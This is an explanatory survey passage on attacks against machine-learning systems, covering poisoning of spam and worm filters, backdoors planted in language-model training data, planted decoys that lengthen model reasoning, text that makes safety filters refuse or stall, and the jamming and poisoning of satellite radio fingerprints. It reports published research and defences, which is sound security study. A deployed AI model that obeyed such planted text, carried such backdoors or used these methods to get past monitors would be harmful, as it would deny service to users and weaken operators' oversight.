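Similar attacks can work on systems that generate rules for blocking network traffic. One such system, Polygraph, is designed to recognise viruses that change their form from copy to copy. One of its learning methods resembles that of SpamBayes and weighs features by how strongly they indicate malicious traffic. In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song proposed a *correlated outlier attack* on Polygraph. The attacker adds features of ordinary traffic to malicious samples, so Polygraph learns to treat those features as signs of a virus and blocks harmless traffic that contains them. Nelson and colleagues note that this attack had not been tried on a real system.

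Autograph generates rules against worms (programs that spread across a network on their own) without a human labeller. It first looks for machines that behave as if they were infected, especially those that scan the network for other machines to contact. It then turns recurring patterns in their traffic into blocking rules. In Chung and Mok's *allergy attack*, as Barreno and colleagues describe it, the attacker's machine scans the network until Autograph classifies it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a chosen resource. Autograph generates a rule against the pattern, and the rule blocks real users who request the same resource.

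The attackers of SpamBayes, Polygraph and Autograph all want the defender to recognise their data as malicious. Checking the labels more carefully is no defence, because the labels are correct. The harm comes from the ordinary features that the attackers put in the malicious examples.

### How much poison can defeat any learner?

These attacks exploit particular learning methods, so a better method might resist them. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that there is a limit to how far this can go. They used a framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In it, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a classifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Suppose an attacker has complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. The attacker can in general prevent success if

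$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

For a tolerated error of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose two possible rules disagree only in one region, which contains 10% of genuine inputs. Of 1,000 training examples, 909 are genuine and 91 come from the attacker. About 91 of the genuine examples fall in the disputed region, and the attacker puts all 91 of its own there with the opposite label. Both labels are then equally common in the region, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right. If it picks the wrong one, it errs on 10% of new inputs, which is the entire error tolerance. For any tolerance ε, the attacker has to match the genuine examples in the region, so β = (1 − β)ε, which gives the bound β = ε/(1 + ε).

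At 1% contamination, the same formula gives an error of only about 1%, but the Aspell attack at that level kept the filter from recognising a third of legitimate mail. Most of that damage therefore probably came from the way SpamBayes learns, and RONI's success against the attack supports this explanation. The comparison is loose because Barreno and colleagues caution that not every learning system fits the PAC framework.

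### A fixed number of documents

Because the bound is a fraction of the training data, it seems that a huge training set should be hard to poison. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the largest training sets. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to predict text that comes mostly from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents.

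Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to associate the trigger with random text writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that an attacker could deny service by placing the trigger on certain websites, so that a model becomes unusable when it retrieves their content.

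The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers trained three models for each combination.

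They then had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, roughly as the number of equally likely options for each next token. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

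The effect was most uniform with 500 documents, when all four model sizes finished with increases of roughly 355 to 460 in Anthropic's graphs. With 250 documents, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. The smallest model was therefore the least affected despite having the highest share of poison, the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts.

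Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they used fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

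### Why more clean data does not help much

The argument behind the Kearns and Li bound may explain this. An attacker has to match the number of genuine examples in the disputed region. A strange trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in genuine text, so there is almost nothing to match, and adding more clean text changes little. The model also makes almost no extra errors on ordinary inputs, so an attack can succeed without violating the PAC standard.

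*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses a mathematical model with a single artificial neuron to analyse how strong a trigger must be when the attacker has poisoned a fraction π of one class of the training data. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so reducing the poisoned fraction to a hundredth of its size means the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the model adapts its features to the data, as modern networks do, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same reduction requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The theory explains why diluting the poison with clean data is a weak defence, but it doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for any size of dataset, since the trigger must still become stronger as the poisoned fraction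 shrinks.

When poison has no trigger, its share of the training data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction r of the training text and measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C r^a$, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to degrade a model for everybody therefore needs more documents as the training set grows, whereas one who only wants it to fail on a chosen phrase may not.

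### Do the backdoors last, and do they extend to other behaviours?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In an earlier experiment described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the *TrojAI Final Report* (2026) of a US research programme on hidden triggers, a gibberish backdoor persisted through post-training after an attacker had poisoned 0.001% of the pretraining data. That is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining data.

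*SilentCall* (2026) tested the constant-number result in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden action through one of its software tools. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The threshold was well above 250, so the required number seems to depend on the behaviour and the training setup. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden, since the backdoor was easy to catch without knowing the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

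A harder test is whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent carry out an attacker's command after clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set. Given 32 attempts at each request, their 4-billion-parameter model obeyed the attacker at least once on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string.

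They then reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents and used the rare string. The rate was 1.4%, against 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount of poison and 0% without the trigger. The effect was far weaker than in Souly and colleagues' study, even though the 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in that study's 250 documents. The harder behaviour or the added post-training could explain this, since both differed from the earlier study. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so these small figures are weak evidence of how the effect depends on the number of documents.

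### Getting the documents into the training set

An attacker also has to get 250 documents past the developer's data processing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in website comment sections would get through. They simulated the posting on stored copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages that would yield a poisoned document.

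At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. This is probably optimistic for a gibberish attack. Graf and colleagues planted readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly nonsense.

Anthropic argues that this kind of access has always been the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. It also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

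RONI in its original form would be impractical for that inspection, because the defender would have to train new models for every document and include a trigger they don't know in the quiz. A more practical defence may be to have a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers already do for other reasons. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison in denial-of-service documents, but about two-thirds of the false claims planted to influence a model's beliefs remained.

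## Can an attacker deny service without touching the training data?

Barreno and colleagues thought in 2010 that an attacker could deny service without touching the training data, but suspected that attacking something other than the learning component would usually be easier. Almost any ordinary denial-of-service attack counts as an exploratory availability attack, yet they found few in the research literature that worked through a system's learning component. An attacker can flood a server, or jam the radio signal that a fingerprinting model takes as input, without knowing anything about the model.

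They did offer two hypothetical cases. In one, an intrusion prevention system blocks every machine that sends an intrusion, and the attacker sends intrusions under the forged address of a legitimate machine. The classifier correctly recognises the traffic as malicious, but the system then blocks the wrong machine. In the other, a spam filter searches images for advertisements, which can take much longer than checking text. The attacker sends many emails with images, and the extra work delays or stops other people's mail, even if the classifier labels every email correctly.

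Both ideas have since become lines of research, largely because of language models. Some researchers study inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual, as the images did with the spam filter. Others study inputs that make a protective system refuse legitimate users.

### Inputs that take more work

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, contrast these inputs, which they call latency attacks, with flooding. A flood consists of many requests or very large ones, so a defender can limit their number and size. A latency attack can be a single request of ordinary size that causes a great deal of computation inside the model, so it often passes both limits. It may also leave the model's answer unchanged, and then a defender who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

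Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 as *sponge examples*. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they started from the observation that two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros. Many units in the network output zero on a typical input, but fewer do on a sponge example, so the hardware has less to skip.

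According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased energy use and delay about 30-fold on language-processing models whose internals the attackers knew. In a test without this knowledge, a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

The method has limits. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros automatically, so on such hardware an attacker has no saving to remove. An attacker without access to the model's internals also has to search for a sponge example by sending trial inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) warns that this search can take prohibitively long, partly because the target responds more slowly as the search succeeds.

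Object detectors, which cars use to find pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images, have a different weakness. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so an image that produces ten times as many candidates can require a hundred times as many comparisons. The extra comparisons may delay detection so much that the car recognises a pedestrian too late to brake.

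A language model gives an attacker more opportunity to deny service. It writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text, so the input influences how long the model runs. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can take tens of thousands of tokens for a single prompt.

### Lengthening a model's reasoning

An attacker can target a model while it answers someone else's question. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in web pages and files that an application might retrieve for its answer. The model worked on the decoy in its reasoning, which providers often hide from users, and then answered the original question as usual.

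A general-purpose decoy, tested on nine models, made OpenAI's o1 use 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of 100 factual questions and 46 times as many on another, without making it less accurate. The difference comes almost entirely from how many reasoning tokens the model needed without the attack, which was 570 for the first set and only 160 for the second. Under attack, it used between 7,000 and 7,500 in both cases. A large multiplier may therefore mean only that the original question was easy.

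Tailoring the decoy to the surrounding text had a larger effect. GPT-5 went from 560 reasoning tokens to about 15,500, or 27.7 times as many. Newer models were no more resistant to the general decoy. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from February 2025. In coding agents, the most effective placement increased reasoning 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the programs the agents wrote still passed every test.

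Other researchers assume that the attacker sends the requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that take other models a long time to solve. Across ten models, the puzzles produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries. A filter for unnatural text and signs of deliberate overload caught only 0.2% of them. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, tried to make the model keep doubting itself. They lengthened answers to school mathematics problems by up to 31.5 times with full access to the model, and by up to 18.5 times when they could only send it queries.

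Pricing affects how attractive these attacks are. An attacker who pays per token also pays for the long answers. Under a flat subscription, which is the situation Liu and colleagues have in mind, the provider bears most of the cost. With a planted decoy, whoever runs the application or asked the question pays.

### When a long answer delays other people

The extra work denies service when it uses up capacity that legitimate users need, not merely when it raises the bill. For example, a service that can generate 20,000 tokens per second can complete 40 ordinary answers per second if each takes 500 tokens.

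| Share of requests whose output grows tenfold | Average output in tokens | Requests per second the service can bear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40 |
| 10% | 950 | 21 |
| All | 5,000 | 4 |

If average output grows tenfold, capacity falls from 40 requests per second to 4. To cause that, an attacker would probably need to plant a decoy in a source that nearly every request retrieves. But an attacker who sends only a tenth of the requests can still nearly halve capacity, to about 21 per second. The service could then handle 15 requests per second, attacks included, without turning anyone away, but at 30 the queue would grow by about nine requests every second.

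Liu and colleagues found a similar loss in a simulation. When puzzles made up 10% of requests and each answer was limited to about 32,000 tokens, the server completed 4.3 legitimate requests per minute instead of 8.5. The puzzles took up 64% of its computing time.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on a server that handled up to 16 requests at once. Even when attacks made up 50–75% of the requests, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens came about 7% more slowly.

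*Continuous batching* protected the server. In this common technique, a waiting request starts as soon as any running request finishes. A very long answer occupies one slot for a long time, but short requests keep passing through the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker mostly delays the attacker's own requests.

Much of the conflict between the two experiments probably arises because the simulated server handled one request at a time, so everybody had to wait behind each puzzle. Services that use batching should do better, but only while they have spare capacity. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument that batching protects a service assumes free memory and some unused capacity. When they designed another attack to fill the server's memory, the wait for a first token grew by a factor of up to 742. Miao and colleagues' attack also slowed responses on their own test server,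 and in extreme cases it exhausted the graphics processor and the service failed completely.

All these measurements come from researchers' own tests and simulations. They are good evidence that such attacks can work under some conditions, but they don't show that anyone has used one to take down a live service.

### Making a safety filter refuse

Many services check requests to a language model with a safety filter, often another language model that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. Most research on these filters concerns *jailbreaks*, which exploit false negatives to get harmful requests past them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attack that exploits false positives instead. The attacker adds a short piece of text to a harmless request, which makes the filter classify the whole request as unsafe.

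Researchers with full access to Llama Guard 3, a filter whose parameters are public, found additions of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of legitimate requests. The additions did not need to contain an obviously harmful instruction. Later versions of the filter were more vulnerable than the first. When the added text could appear anywhere in the request, the attack caused the original Llama Guard to block 53.5% of requests and Llama Guard 3 to block 83.5%.

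The attack was much weaker on models whose internals were secret. Additions found through queries alone blocked up to 53% of requests to GPT-3.5, but less than 16% of requests to GPT-4o. Text optimised for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o.

The larger obstacle is getting the text into other people's requests. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a *prompt template*, the stored text that a user's software puts around each request. The attacker might do this by breaking into the user's computer or persuading the user to install a malicious template. An attacker who can do that can also do plenty of other damage, so the 2010 argument about easier routes still partly applies. Zhang and colleagues respond that a run of refusals attracts less suspicion than software that has stopped working.

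Other attacks avoid this obstacle by planting text in documents that the system looks up. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker documents", which the program retrieves for a chosen question and which keep the model from answering it. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues used this method to exploit safety training. Their planted passages draw the model's attention to a dangerous request that the user never made, so the model refuses to answer.

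They tested eight models on three collections of questions and counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. With one planted passage per question and no knowledge of the search program, they made GPT-4 refuse 79% of the questions in one collection and about 25% in each of the other two. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 97%, 69% and 58% of the questions in the three collections. These models are several years old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The attacker has to anticipate the question well enough for the search program to retrieve the passage.

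### Slowing down the safety filter

AI agents, which click, buy and run programs on a user's behalf, combine both weaknesses. Some have a filter, a separate model that reasons about whether each proposed action is safe, and the agent has to wait for the result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in web pages and files that made such filters produce a far longer safety analysis than the action required, with 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. Older attacks that try to distract a model with unrelated puzzles barely worked because the filters kept to the safety analysis, whereas the planted text made that analysis longer.

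An obvious remedy is a time limit on each check, but the operator must then decide whether to block or allow an action whose check times out. Zhou and colleagues tried both policies on a test shopping site with a limit of 30 seconds. When the system blocked such actions, it stopped 34 of 55, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks instead of five. When the system allowed them, the agent completed six tasks, but in one it submitted a payment that the filter had never approved.

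In Barreno's terms, the same planted text causes an availability violation under one policy and can enable an integrity violation under the other. Ten tasks are too few to measure the rates well, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The harm can also spread between agents. When several shared one filter, a single planted document reduced their combined output by 23% and made unaffected agents wait around two minutes.

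### Limits and what they cost

The most direct defence is a cap on output length. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, lowering the cap from about 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the loss of legitimate throughput from 50% to 28.5%. The lower cap would also cut off long answers that people want, and Liu and colleagues note that many providers set the cap at 16,000 tokens or more for this reason. Gu and colleagues add that a limit has to apply to the work that enters a computationally intensive stage, because a limit on the results that leave it doesn't bound the computation. For example, a cap on the visible answer would not limit hidden reasoning.

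Rate limits restrict how many requests each user can send, so they work poorly against attacks that need few requests. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends tracking how much computation each user consumes and slowing down those who exceed a budget. But this also slows down heavy legitimate users, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Budgets work especially badly against planted decoys, because a decoy uses up the budget of a user who asked an innocent question.

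Separate queues, or a scheduler that accounts for how much each request has already consumed, can keep long requests from crowding out short ones. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that such scheduling was highly effective against sustained attacks. However, users who legitimately need long, uninterrupted answers have to wait longer for them.

Caching means storing earlier work and reusing it when the same request comes again. Liu and colleagues discuss caching the model's processing of the prompt, and they trained their attack to produce varied puzzles partly to get around this. Such caching would save little computation anyway, since their typical puzzle had 181 tokens and the output nearly 19,000. Caching complete answers would save much more, but legitimate users might then receive outdated answers.

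A defender can counter planted text by having another model rewrite retrieved documents before the main model reads them. Kumar and colleagues found that this reduced the increase in reasoning from about sixfold to 1.5 times or less. The rewriting also removed or distorted some of the information needed to answer the questions. The model answered 40–50% of the questions correctly with this defence, compared with 60% with neither an attack nor a defence.

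## Why does the attacker gain when a fingerprinting model is taken offline?

An attacker gains when a fingerprinting model goes offline because the model no longer checks anyone, including the attacker. Garcia and colleagues argue in one sentence of their 2018 paper that if an attacker makes a fingerprinting model unusable, its owner has to take it offline and loses whatever security it provided. They do not test this claim, since their experiments concern impostors who get past a working model. The attack combines two goals that Barreno's scheme separates. It begins as an availability violation, with legitimate users turned away, and ends as an integrity violation, with impostors let in.

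The idea goes back to 2006, when Barreno and colleagues remarked that an attack might force an administrator to disable a detector. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues explained how a spammer could profit from this. If a filter discards enough legitimate mail, its user will probably switch it off and then see the spammer's advertisements. The spammer does not have to train the filter on those advertisements, and may not have written them yet.

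An attacker who wants the model taken offline needs the victim to notice that it is failing. Barreno and colleagues observe that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, while an undetected failure can be even more dangerous. It also helps the attacker if the cause stays unclear, because an operator who recognises an attack can look for a remedy other than shutting the model down.

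### How many false positives make a model not worth running?

Barreno and colleagues say that a false positive rate of 10% makes a spam filter unusable, but they do not derive the figure. An operator can calculate the threshold for its own model by comparing what it loses by running the model with what it would lose without it.

Suppose a login gate faces $N_I$ impostors a month, of whom the model detects a fraction d, and each impostor who gets in causes a loss L. The gate also handles $N_U$ legitimate logins, of which it wrongly rejects a fraction f at a cost c each. With the model on, the operator pays $N_I(1-d)L$ for missed impostors and $N_U f c$ for wrongful rejections. With the model off, every impostor gets in, which costs $N_I L$. The model is worth keeping as long as

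$$N_I\, d\, L > N_U\, f\, c$$

so the break-even false positive rate is

$$f^* = \frac{N_I\, d\, L}{N_U\, c}$$

In an invented example, the gate faces 10 impostors and 10,000 legitimate logins a month. The model detects 95% of impostors, each successful impostor costs 500, and each wrongful rejection costs 5. The model therefore prevents 4,750 in losses a month, while rejecting every legitimate login would cost 50,000, so it breaks even when it wrongly rejects 9.5% of legitimate logins.

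| False positive rate | Cost of wrongful rejections | Cost of missed impostors | Total with model on | Total with model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 250 | 750 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 2,750 | 5,000 |
| 9.5% | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 250 | 10,250 | 5,000 |

An operator who can switch the model off need not pay more than 5,000, the cost of the gate without a model, however many false positives the attacker causes. This limit holds only if the operator has not come to depend on the model, for example by abolishing passwords when introducing it.

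It also holds only if the number of impostors stays the same, and an attacker who has just forced the model offline has good reason to send more. With 40 impostors, running without the model costs 20,000 a month, and the break-even false positive rate rises to 38%. An operator who sees a false positive rate of 20% and counts last month's 10 impostors will switch the model off. If 40 then arrive, the operator loses 9,000 more than if the model had stayed on.

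A model that guards against rare intrusions is the easiest to force offline. With one impostor a month, the break-even rate in the example is only 0.95%. An attacker can therefore make the model look less worthwhile by staying away until it is off.

### Jamming a satellite's fingerprint

The calculation matters in practice only if attackers can raise the false positive rate that far. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on messages from satellites. Many older satellites have no cryptographic protection, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can forge their messages. Upgrading a satellite in orbit is extremely difficult, but its operator can check the radio fingerprint of each message received on the ground.

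SATIQ, a model that the same researchers published in 2023, does this for the Iridium communications satellites. It reduces the header at the start of each message to a compact fingerprint and measures the fingerprint's distance from a stored reference message from the same transmitter. SATIQ accepts the message if the distance is below a threshold. The researchers had 1.7 million messages, collected over 40 days from 66 satellites with 48 transmitters each.

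For the jamming attack, they used SATIQ's parameters to compute a weak signal that moves a message's fingerprint as far as possible from where it should be. They fitted the signal to up to 100 messages at once and shifted its phase at random, so that it would not need to align exactly with the satellite's radio wave. They then added it to new messages, with the threshold set so that SATIQ accepted 95% of legitimate messages without jamming.

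SATIQ rejected half of the legitimate messages once the jamming reached between −40 and −30 decibels relative to the satellite's signal. At −30 decibels, the jamming has a thousandth of the signal's power. Random noise needed about half the signal's power, roughly 500 times as much, to cause the same error rate.

Random noise of about that strength also caused a 50% error rate in the ordinary Iridium decoder, so a conventional jammer has little reason to target fingerprints. The optimised signal is so much weaker that most messages should still be readable. The operator would receive messages that look normal except for their fingerprint, and could accept them all again by switching off the fingerprint check, but this would also let through any forged messages.

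The attacker in this experiment had some advantages, including access to SATIQ's parameters, which are public. Smailes and colleagues rely on earlier research for their view that an attacker without the parameters could design the signal on a similar model. The attacker also has to transmit near the ground station, in time with the message header. The researchers used recorded messages and a device that simulates radio conditions, and did not jam a live receiver. They note that an attacker in a noisy environment might want to use more power. A radio that can transmit at the required rate costs about $440, so the equipment is not much of an obstacle.

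### Why denial can be easier than impersonation

An attacker who can disturb a device's fingerprint might prefer to make it match another device's. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder that is than disturbing the fingerprint. The model it tested recognised ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology. When the attacker knew everything about the model, a disturbance at −30 decibels reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%.

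At the same strength, the attacker could make the model attribute only 21.3% of packets to one chosen device. Raising that share to 98.9% required a strength of −5 decibels, about a third of the signal's power and more than 300 times as strong as before. Causing any misclassification is easier than causing a particular one, which gives an attacker a reason to aim for a shutdown first.

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew very little, practised on different devices and a different type of model, and could begin the disturbance only after detecting the start of a packet. In one such test, the model misidentified 81.7% of packets with the disturbance at −18 decibels, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The results show how fragile the classifier is, but the decibel figures are not directly comparable with those for the satellite because the researchers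 added the disturbance directly to the model's processed input rather than over the air.

Attackers can also spoil a fingerprint without radio interference. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) discuss models that recognise computers by tiny differences in how their components perform. They point out that an attacker could change the conditions around a machine to make it look like another or to make identification unusable. Changes in temperature did not disrupt their own model, which identified 45 Raspberry Pi computers. But the accuracy of an earlier system they review fell to 50.3% when its machines were merely restarted.

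### Poisoning the stored references

Jamming stops working when the attacker stops transmitting. Smailes and colleagues also designed a poisoning attack on SATIQ with lasting effects. In the version they studied, the system replaces a stored reference message whenever a new message is close enough for acceptance but differs enough to suggest that the fingerprint has changed. If e(S) is the fingerprint of message S, u the update threshold and a the acceptance threshold, each poisoned message $S_{i+1}$ has to satisfy

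$$u < \text{dist}(e(S_i), e(S_{i+1})) < a$$

The attacker computes a chain of messages, each closer than the last to the fingerprint of the attacker's own transmitter. SATIQ accepts each message and updates its reference, so by the end of the chain it accepts the attacker's transmitter as the satellite.

In the *exclusive* form of the attack, the reference moves so far that SATIQ rejects the real satellite. The *inclusive* form also keeps every new message within distance a of the original reference, so that SATIQ accepts both transmitters. Exclusive poisoning worked for a wide range of acceptance thresholds, although stricter thresholds required more steps and the strictest prevented it. Inclusive poisoning failed at thresholds below about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the attack could not find a fingerprint close enough to both transmitters.

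Exclusive poisoning violates both availability and integrity, and the real satellite's rejected messages may alert the operator, which helps an attacker who wants the model taken offline. Inclusive poisoning doesn't cause these rejections, and as long as the operator trusts the model, they will accept the forged messages it approves. An attacker who achieves this is better off leaving the model on. Smailes and colleagues suggest using inclusive poisoning for as long as possible, then finishing with exclusive poisoning.

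The attack is harder to start than jamming because the attacker must already be able to get messages into the system, either by forging them or by briefly breaking into the computer that stores the references. The researchers computed the poisoned messages but did not transmit them, and they leave open whether cheap radios could reproduce them accurately enough.

### Forging the fingerprint, and a detector for forgeries

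An attacker who can forge messages easily enough doesn't need to disable the fingerprinting model. The simplest forgery is to replay a recorded header from the real satellite, but the attacker's transmitter adds its own flaws to the signal. To cancel these flaws, Smailes and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks. The generator adjusted each message before transmission, and the discriminator learned to tell the results from genuine messages.

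They measured success by SATIQ's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the model accepts forgeries at the same rate as it rejects genuine messages. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Radio conditions | Simple replay | Replay with adjusted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense urban, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

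The adjustment helped a great deal in good radio conditions but hardly at all in bad ones. SATIQ also performed poorly against simple replay, so even an attacker without the neural networks would often have succeeded.

The discriminator can also serve as a defence. Its equal error rate was about 0.4% on replays from the radios used in training and from other radios of the same design. On an older set of replays from a type of radio not used in training, the rate was 15.9%, about twice SATIQ's 7.7% on the same recordings. The researchers recommend training it on several types of radio before anyone relies on it. Its main advantage is that it can learn from a single transmitter, whereas SATIQ needs data from many, so the operator of one satellite could use it. They tested it only against replayed messages, so the results don't show whether it protects against jamming.

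*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an even weaker model. Four legitimate transmitters enrolled with a receiver in a laboratory, and an attacker about two metres from the receiver recorded and replayed their signals. The attacker passed for a legitimate device in 95.96% of cases. The classifier could choose only among the four enrolled devices, which favoured the attacker, but rejecting low-confidence answers still did not provide enough protection. In the invented login example, a model that stopped only 4% of impostors would have a break-even false positive rate of 0.4%. The operator would lose almost nothing by taking it offline, so an attacker would gain very little.

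### Does traffic pass when the model is off?

The argument by Garcia and colleagues holds only if people can still log in after the model goes offline. A *fail-open* system lets traffic through when its protection stops working, and a *fail-closed* system blocks it.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998) identified the fail-open problem in network intrusion detectors in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, long before Barreno's classification. These detectors watch traffic passively, so if one breaks down, the network keeps working unmonitored. All four of the popular products they tested were vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks. Later researchers counted such attacks as a way to evade detectors. In *Evasion Techniques*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) list exhausting a detector's resources among five common ways to evade it, along with methods such as splitting malicious data into small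 packets.

A fingerprint check added to an old satellite system is a similar case. The receiver can decode messages without the check, and operators want it because the satellite offers no cryptographic alternative. Switching it off leaves messages with no authentication, so the argument that an attacker gains by taking the model offline is strongest here.

A fail-closed design prevents this gain. Shoulder's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') (CWE-636)* treats failing open as a design flaw and recommends refusing access by default. ATO Pathways' *The IDPS must fail to a secure state* reproduces a rule that intrusion detection and prevention systems must keep enforcing their access controls if they crash. myctrl.tools reproduces a similar rule for firewalls and routers.

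These rules cover equipment that breaks down. A poisoned or jammed model keeps running but gives too many wrong answers, so no automatic rule takes effect, and a person has to decide whether to switch it off and what should happen next.

Failing closed also gives an attacker who only wants to deny service exactly that, immediately. In the login example, refusing all 10,000 legitimate logins would cost 50,000 a month, ten times the loss from letting every impostor in. Refusing everyone would cost less than admitting everyone only if each impostor caused a loss of more than 5,000. That may be true of a bank vault but probably not of a discussion forum. During a long closure, the operator will also come under pressure to let people in by hand, which would give the attacker the open access that failing closed was meant to prevent.

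In a mailing-list discussion about whether denial of service makes a system more secure, Wagner (2005, *A fun smackdown*) replied that whether integrity or availability comes first depends on the system's goals. The internet company Cloudflare gave availability more weight after an outage in December 2025. According to sysdesign-wiki, if a configuration file is corrupt, Cloudflare's systems will return to a known good state or let traffic through without a security score. Some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

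### What a second check changes

Garcia and colleagues mention that recent authentication systems combine fingerprints with traditional credentials such as passwords, PINs or keys. How much this protects a gate depends on whether users must pass both checks or only one of them.

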